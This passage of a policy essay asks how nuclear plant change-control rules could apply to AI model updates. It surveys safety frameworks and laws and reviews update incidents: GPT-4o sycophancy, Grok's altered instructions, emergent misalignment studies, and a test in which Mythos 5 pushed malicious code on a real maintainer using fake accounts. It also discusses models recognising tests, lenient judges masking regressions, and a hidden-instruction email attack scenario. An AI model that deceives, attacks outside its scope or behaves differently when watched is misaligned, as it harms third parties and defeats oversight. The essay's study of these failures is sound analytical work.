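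Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its models against "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment for the first public release of a new frontier model. It requires another for a later version of the same model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The programming practice might well qualify. The email connection may qualify too, depending on whether "capabilities" includes what a model can access as well as what it can do.

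All three companies first used numerical thresholds to decide when to test their models. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Compute was never a good measure of danger, and the companies had reason to want a measure more closely tied to risk. But with numerical thresholds, an outsider with access to the training records could have checked whether a test was due.

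### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks.

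The California act does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The act requires the developer to explain in a published framework how it makes that decision.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. A voluntary promise is therefore enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. The company can change the promise, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic sets out its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance document, so the triggers in its Responsible Scaling Policy are not necessarily the ones California can enforce.

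New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and as amended it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Either law could face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach and refer them to a task force that could challenge them in court. The order singled out a Colorado law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted at the time that the order left unclear which other laws would be listed.

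### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks. They can show compliance by following the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

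Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools, more computation when the model runs, and changes in how products use the model. If a change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before making the change available. It must also review its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

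Both halves of the example could therefore require a new assessment in Europe before release. The developer still makes the first judgment about whether the update undermines its earlier justification. But it has to compare the update with a written argument that the AI Office already holds, which is a more definite test than whether a model is "significantly more capable".

A separate threshold applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, the modifier takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold instead.

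Very little fine-tuning comes near that threshold. The threshold mainly determines who is responsible, and it spares thousands of small companies from writing risk reports about models they only adapted. It does not mean that smaller modifications are harmless. It also does not exempt the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's development, however little computation it uses.

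### Federal access before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some officials had wanted a mandatory framework. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary version and a 30-day testing window. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

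Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the publicly available version of Mythos, and Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using it. In practice everybody lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the controls, and the government had not used formal tests or an agreed threshold. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

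OpenAI was next, on June 26, when it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone. It said the government had requested this. OpenAI's own framework had not required a limited preview. The company had rated the three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized those risks. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

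Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the argument at greater length. Conner writes that no single step created the system, but that the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company would find it hard to treat a request as optional.

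One legal objection to calling this licensing is that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute. Just Security, another legal publication, made this argument and said courts would immediately thwart any attempt. That is probably right about a formal permit system, but the Commerce Department already had export control powers and used them. It is less clear whether those powers properly extend to a chatbot that the public can use. Transformer's article argues that the government used export law for something it was never designed to do.

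Conner's argument is convincing about the most capable new models, though it rests on two cases within a month. It is much less certain as a description of how the government treats updates. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain information about the framework. In October, Conner still listed as an open question which models it covers.

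The think tank's article describes frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. If the unpublished framework uses a relative standard like that, any update to the leading model would count, since the updated model would at least match the current leader. Even a big improvement to a model that was far behind might not count.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based," PYMNTS reported. A nuclear licensee can dispute a decision by citing the text of the rule, but an AI developer outside the federal discussions has no text to cite. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

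In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Who can inspect, and who can stop a release

| Arrangement | Who decides if an update needs review | Who is told | Who can inspect | Who can stop a release | Penalty |
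|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its board, trust and staff; the public, with redactions | Reviewers whom Anthropic chooses with the trust's approval | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Its leadership and a board committee; the public, through system cards | Testers whom OpenAI invites | OpenAI | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google | Google's internal councils; the public, through model reports | Testers whom Google invites | Google | None |
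| California's SB 53 | The developer, by a method it publishes | The public; a state office, for serious incidents | No routine inspection | Nobody, under this act | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The public; a state office | No routine inspection | Nobody, under this act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, under conditions in the code | The AI Office | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, which can restrict or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
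| US federal framework | Not public | The federal government | The federal government | No formal power, but Commerce has used export controls | None published; breaking export controls is punishable |

The trust in the first row is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the trust. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the trust only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

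Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly, and their comments may come after the board has received the report. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside firm to check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

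In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than the policy. He reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's, and proposes that legislation require them along with risk assessments, testing and audits. An embedded evaluator could see updates that never get a system card. This arrangement would be closer to the NRC's resident inspectors than anything in the table, except that the company would have invited the evaluators.

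For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act on August 2, 2026, so it has had little time to show how it would use this power against an undeclared update.

So far, developers have imposed many of the pauses themselves. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its policy requires delays only in narrow circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research. Otherwise, Anthropic can pause and resume releases as it sees fit.

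## Whether small model updates have small effects

A developer that decides for itself which updates need review has to judge how much each one will change the model. The nuclear rule requires a similar judgment when it allows no more than minimal increases. An engineer who fits a slower valve can usually work out how the delay will affect the plant. Many small updates to AI models change little beyond what their makers intended, but several have altered a model's behavior far more than their size or purpose suggested.

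### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

The update involved reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency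 to tell users what they want to hear.

A small shift in the balance between signals can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead (the numbers are invented). If the main signal has 65 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins, 1.3 to 1.05. If the main signal's weight falls to 55 percent, the flattering answer wins, 1.35 to 1.1, and training then pushes the model toward flattery whenever such a choice comes up.

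The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of math, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, but that trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the update had trained the model to win.

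Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh the impressions of a few people against favorable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior could endanger users' mental health. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The full return to the old version then took about 24 hours.

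According to OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It expected a fairly subtle update and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It then promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, and added tests for sycophancy.

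That conclusion may be too strong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account mentions no other rollback. But the company had no release test for sycophancy during that time, so a milder version of the same problem could have gone unnoticed.

### Grok's changed instructions

A developer can also change a model's behavior without training it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend in 2025 and told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

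On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the apology on Grok's account, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the cause was an update to code that runs before the model does. The apology said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and that some of Grok's replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

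To find the cause, xAI experimented with the instructions and identified three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI's statement, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

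A reviewer might have questioned the first passage, but the other two look like ordinary advice on style. Their effect depended on the posts Grok was answering. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed, so the same passages might have done less harm in another chatbot.

An earlier change to Grok had also affected its answers on unrelated subjects. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI explains that someone altered Grok's instructions without authorization on May 14 to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that the change had bypassed its review process for instructions.

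### Insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects

The GPT-4o and Grok cases each involved a single product, and outsiders know about the causes mainly from the companies. Researchers have studied unexpected effects under more controlled conditions since 2025, when Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on a narrow task, using 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a desire to kill humans or take over the world, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

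The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked after seeing which ones gave interesting results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it would still be alarming in a product with millions of users.

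*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also summarizes the controls that Betley and colleagues ran. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So an update that trains a model on the same kind of insecure code could be harmful or harmless, depending on the apparent reason the code was written.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that the effect extends well beyond code. OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Wrong advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.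 Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from the text it first trains on, including villains and sarcastic advisers. If further training rewards wrong answers, the easiest way for the model to produce them may be to act more like one of these characters. It would then pick up the character's other habits too. To test this, the researchers looked for features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, and found one that was strongly active when the model processed toxic speech by fictional characters. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions.

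Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four models with public weights. Adjusting a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in models that had behaved well. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

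### How reliable the effect is

Emergent misalignment does not happen every time. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 public models, training each on secure and on insecure code with two random seeds (numbers that set the random elements of a training run). Only two models, both very large, showed the effect with both seeds. Three showed it with only one seed, and seven did not show it.

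The three mixed results are the biggest problem for a threshold based on predicted effects. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, became significantly more misaligned with one seed, but with the other the difference was too small to rule out chance. The model, the training data and the amount of training were the same both times. A developer could not have predicted which result it would get, even from a perfect description of the update.

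Other researchers have found high rates of misalignment in deliberately chosen cases. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 percent of unrelated prompts. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, but the results were highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and the effect may partly reflect the choice of test. This sensitivity is a reason to doubt any single percentage, but it also means that seemingly minor differences in the data can determine whether an update is harmful.

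One promising but incomplete remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and found that the models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93 percent of the skill after eight of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, with no significant misalignment. Across the seven runs in which the effect appeared, stopping at the last safe copy preserved an average of 93 percent of the skill. Developers can find that copy only if they are already testing for misalignment.

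A developer can also retrain a model after it becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in one version of GPT-4o with fewer than 150 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a similarly quick recovery depended largely on the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

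Some remedies may only hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that one study of three methods used in production found that they reduced misalignment, but that some of it remained and appeared only in response to certain prompts, some of them harmless. A developer that ran its usual tests after such a repair could wrongly conclude that the model was back to normal.

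### Comparing two versions of a model

Even if developers cannot predict an update's effect from its description, they can build the new version and compare it with the old one before release. This is easier with software than with a pump, because a computer can put the same questions to both versions thousands of times.

Rare behavior takes many attempts to measure. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and an update doubles that rate (again, the numbers are invented). Testers would need about 23,500 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is affordable for short questions but expensive for tasks that take a model hours.

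Testers also need to measure more than one kind of behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior before and after narrow training, using eight public models and 13 training datasets. It found that models with similar overall scores could behave very differently. An update could make one behavior worse and another better while leaving the average unchanged, so a limit on the average alone would miss the change.

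Developers can also compare what happens inside the two versions, a method called model diffing. Wang and colleagues gave the original and retrained models the same prompts and ranked millions of internal features by how much more active each was in the retrained model. They then turned the top features up and down to see which ones changed the model's behavior.

Measuring the toxic persona feature gave an earlier warning than asking the models questions. When only 5 percent of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, the retrained models still scored zero on the misalignment test, but the feature was already substantially more active. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code. A developer who looked only at test scores could have added bad data several times and seen no effect until the threshold was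 close.

The researchers had advantages that a developer might not have. They already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, it was easy to detect, and the training between the two versions was brief. Outsiders would also need access to the weights, which most leading developers do not give them.

Repeated testing has found at least one regression in a leading model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, announced on September 28, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives results from the same test for eight models. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, a model receives a hacking exercise with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers count how often it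 tries to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains public software.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
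| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate barely changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but it fell from 60 percent to 0.3 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Version numbers are a poor measure of how much a developer has changed a model, and here they also poorly predicted how much its behavior changed.

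GPT-5.5's score of zero offers limited reassurance, because when the model did not attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that an attack would be difficult, not that it would be wrong. An update that made such a model better at hacking could therefore make it more dangerous even if its attitude toward attacking stayed the same. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

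### When a model recognizes a test

A comparison between versions is valid only if both versions treat the test in the same way. UK AISI had reason to investigate this after an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

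Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. To find out how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi and colleagues reran the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

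Testing a model only by asking what it would do could therefore miss what it does during a long task. Five of the other six models in this experiment also attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm, though the size of the gap between their answers and actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

A model may detect that it is in a simulation, which can skew the results in either direction. It may attack more readily than in ordinary use if it infers that the people in the scenario are not real, or behave better than usual if it infers that someone is testing its conduct. Testers therefore cannot correct the results by simply adjusting every score up or down.

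Both complicate the results in the table. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate the danger in real use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models' apparent improvement over Mythos 5, the largest in the table, comes from behaving better or from recognizing tests more often.

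Model diffing might help because it does not rely only on a model's answers. But Wang and colleagues tried it on models that misbehaved openly, so their results do not show whether it would expose a model that behaved well only during tests.

### What the size and kind of an update can predict

The amount of training is a poor guide to how a model's behavior will change. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples made it express harmful opinions on unrelated subjects. This took far less computation than the fourfold increase that once triggered a new assessment at Anthropic. Grok's behavior changed without any training. Within a single run on bad data, stopping early often avoids the harm, but the content of the examples matters more than the amount of training.

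The kind of update is more informative than its size, mainly because it can warn reviewers of a risk. A careful reviewer could have guessed that rewarding thumbs-up ratings would encourage flattery, or that a bot told to match the tone of a thread would do badly in a hateful one, but could not have told from this how large the risk was. No kind of update seems to be reliably harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which even benign training raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 percent in one class of models. UK AISI has found that letting an agent use more computation while it works changes how difficult a task it can complete.

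A developer therefore cannot establish from the description of an update that its effects will be minimal. Once it has built the new version, it can measure changes in the behaviors it has tests for, as OpenAI can now do for sycophancy, but it has no comparable way to measure problems nobody has anticipated. If a model often recognizes when it is being tested, even a good score on a known problem is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

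## Applying each part of the nuclear rule to model updates

Section 50.59 depends on engineers predicting most effects of a change before they make it. AI developers often cannot do this, so the whole rule cannot be copied for model updates, but some parts of it could still work.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply 50.59 to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, or international bodies. A newer group examines domestic regulators such as the NRC and recommends, among other things, risk thresholds set in advance and a single outside oversight body. The review does not mention 50.59 or the control of plant changes.

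Two proposals from elsewhere come closer. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats the EU AI Act's rules on "substantial modification" as a template that any AI developer could adopt voluntarily. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would require US government agencies to give notice of "material" changes to the AI models they use and explain the expected effects, while minor adjustments would be exempt. This resembles screening, although most material changes would require notice rather than approval.

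The comparison below is therefore a thought experiment. The facts about existing policies, medical devices and EU law come from the works named. The translated criteria, the example and its numbers, and the judgments about what could be built do not come from any published proposal.

### An approved baseline and fixed limits

A licensee compares each change with a safety analysis report that the NRC relied on when it licensed the plant. The nearest AI equivalent would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers of aviation technology, medical devices and defense software must use safety cases to show that their products stay within a regulator's risk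 limits. It also warns that a safety case may omit important risks, and suggests that reviewers also read a "risk case" from independent experts who have looked for dangers.

AI developers already write much of the necessary material in their system cards and risk reports, but no regulator has accepted these documents as the basis for later updates. The EU's AI Office receives reports on the most capable models, which is a start, but it does not approve the reports.

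The documents are also too vague to compare an update with. A screener could use a statement that a filter stops at least 99 percent of a defined set of attacks and that the safety case depends on it, but not a statement that the filter blocks most requests for weapons advice. The baseline would also have to list the model's instructions, tools, safeguards and test methods. At San Onofre, the rule's test of methods did not cover the faulty flow code because the safety analysis report had never described how engineers modeled the flow.

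Developers would not want to publish all this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested one solution for medical products that use another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer could voluntarily file information with the agency, which would keep it confidential. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule maker that tells the FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company. However, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. A confidential file could hold an AI baseline, but someone would still have to approve it.

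Fixed limits would be easier to build. AI safety frameworks already contain thresholds, but developers can rewrite them without approval, which a licensee cannot do with its technical specifications. A regulator could turn a few thresholds into conditions of release. The best candidates are limits an inspector can check by reading records or settings, such as bans on releasing a model's weights, switching off a required monitor, or letting the model spend money without the user's confirmation. A limit on how deceptive a model may be would be harder to enforce, because the measured level of deception depends on the test.

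### Screening by measurement

A few AI changes, such as redesigning a billing page, are as plainly harmless as putting a new label on a pump. But further training can affect almost anything a model does, and new instructions have had large effects on how models behave on unrelated subjects. A developer therefore could not safely screen out a change to weights, instructions, tools or safeguards based on its description alone.

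A rule for model updates could screen by measurement instead. The developer would build the new version, run a standard set of automated tests on both versions, and write a full evaluation only if some result got worse. This reverses the nuclear order, in which a change fails the screen if a new safety analysis is needed to show that it is acceptable. Testing first is practical for software because running short tests costs little.

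Running many comparisons produces false alarms. Suppose the developer runs 200 comparisons and flags any difference that would arise by chance only one time in 20. Even an update that changed nothing would produce about ten flags, so nearly every update would need an evaluation. The developer could divide the one-in-20 standard by 200, flagging only differences that would arise by chance one time in 4,000, but the tests would then have to be larger. In the earlier example, detecting a doubling of dangerous advice would take about 61,000 conversations with each version instead of 23,500.

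This kind of screen could be built now for short conversations and known problems. It would be much more expensive for long tasks, and it would miss any problem that has no test.

### One update against eight translated criteria

The update in the earlier example gives the model two more months of programming training and connects it to users' email. Suppose an approved safety case assumed that the model could not read private messages or act outside the chat window. In the translation below, "accident" means a harmful event, such as the model helping with a cyberattack, and "malfunction" means the failure of a safeguard.

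| Would the update | Email connection | Programming training | Can present tests tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) make a known harmful event more than minimally more frequent? | Probably | Unknown | Only for large increases |
| (ii) make a safeguard more than minimally likelier to fail? | Probably | Unknown | For known attacks |
| (iii) make a harmful event more than minimally worse? | Yes | Probably | Largely |
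| (iv) make a safeguard's failure more than minimally worse? | Yes | Probably | Largely |
| (v) create a new type of harmful event? | Yes | Nobody can rule it out | No |
| (vi) let a safeguard fail with a new result, such as several failing together? | Yes | Possibly | In part |
| (vii) exceed or alter a fixed limit? | Depends on the limit | No, in this example | Yes |
| (viii) depart from the approved tests? | No, if the developer only adds tests | No, if it keeps the same tests | Yes, from its records |

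Under the NRC's approach to grouping, the developer would have to review the two halves separately, because neither depends on the other. For AI, the developer should also review them together, because the combination is more dangerous than either half alone. For example, a stranger could email the user hidden instructions, and a model that now programs better might write a malicious attachment and forward it to everyone in the address book.

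The email connection needs approval because a model that can read and send mail can leak secrets, which the safety case assumed was impossible. The developer can determine this without running any tests. The FDA is considering a similar way of sorting generative AI devices. According to Covington (2026), risk would depend on how strongly a device directs its users or acts on its own, and on the consequences of a wrong output. A developer can assess much of both factors from a list of what the model is allowed to do.

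The programming training is harder to judge. Tests can measure whether the new version writes better malware when its safeguards are off, which bears on criteria (iii) and (iv). If it does, the developer still has to decide how much improvement counts as more than minimal, and AI has no equivalent of the NRC's formula for radiation doses.

Criterion (i) would be hard to apply to model updates because small increases in rare failures are hard to measure. The nuclear industry's figure for a minimal increase in accident frequency is 10 percent. If the old version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, a developer would need about 1.6 million conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise. A threshold at double the old rate would require about one-seventieth as many conversations, but it would be far more permissive, particularly if each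 update could double the rate again.

A strict reading of criterion (v) would require the regulator's approval for every training run, because nobody can show that training creates no possibility of a new kind of harm. The nuclear rule avoids this by counting only credible accidents. Engineers can often judge which accidents are credible for pipes and pumps, but they have little experience to help them judge which new kinds of misbehavior are credible in a model. A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance whether an update needs approval when its risks are unclear.

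Criterion (vi) is more practical to apply. Some developers use one AI model to monitor another. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the same training could cause the model to misbehave and the monitor to miss it. A reviewer can check whether the two share weights or training data, just as a nuclear engineer checks whether redundant channels run the same program.

For criterion (vii), suppose that the filter must stop a fixed minimum of 99 percent of the specified attacks, and that it stopped 99.6 percent before the update and stops 99.3 percent afterward. The update passes, although the share of attacks that get through has risen from 0.4 to 0.7 percent. That increase would also count under criterion (ii), but it is less than a doubling.

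### Control of the tests

Criterion (viii) of the nuclear rule prevents a licensee from gaining margin by switching to a more lenient calculation. AI developers choose their own tests, decide how hard to push the model in them, and often use another model, called a judge, to grade the answers.

Changing the judge can hide a decline in safety, just as changing a pressure calculation can. Suppose the old judge rates 2 percent of the old model's answers and 3 percent of the new model's as harmful, while a new, more lenient judge rates 1 percent and 1.5 percent as harmful. A developer that compared its published figure of 2 percent with the new figure of 1.5 percent would report an improvement, although both judges found that the new model's rate of harmful answers was 50 percent higher than the old model's.

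A simple remedy is for the developer to keep the old model and the old judge, then grade both the old and new models with both the old and new judges. An outside body could also keep some of the questions secret so that nobody could train on them. Both measures cost less than rerunning an old analysis at a power plant.

An AI judge used to evaluate model updates can still be wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses evidence, much of it from preprints, that judges from different model families share errors and that models trained on medical scoring guides learn to exploit the scoring. The FDA's guidance on updates to medical AI calls for justified reference standards and separate test data, but according to the paper it sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update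 an AI judge has selected.

Freezing the tests would not work for long either, because models improve until they answer every question correctly. An AI regulator would have to approve new methods much more often than the NRC does. It might end up approving the developer's process for validating tests, as the NRC now proposes to do for calculation methods.

### Records and inspection

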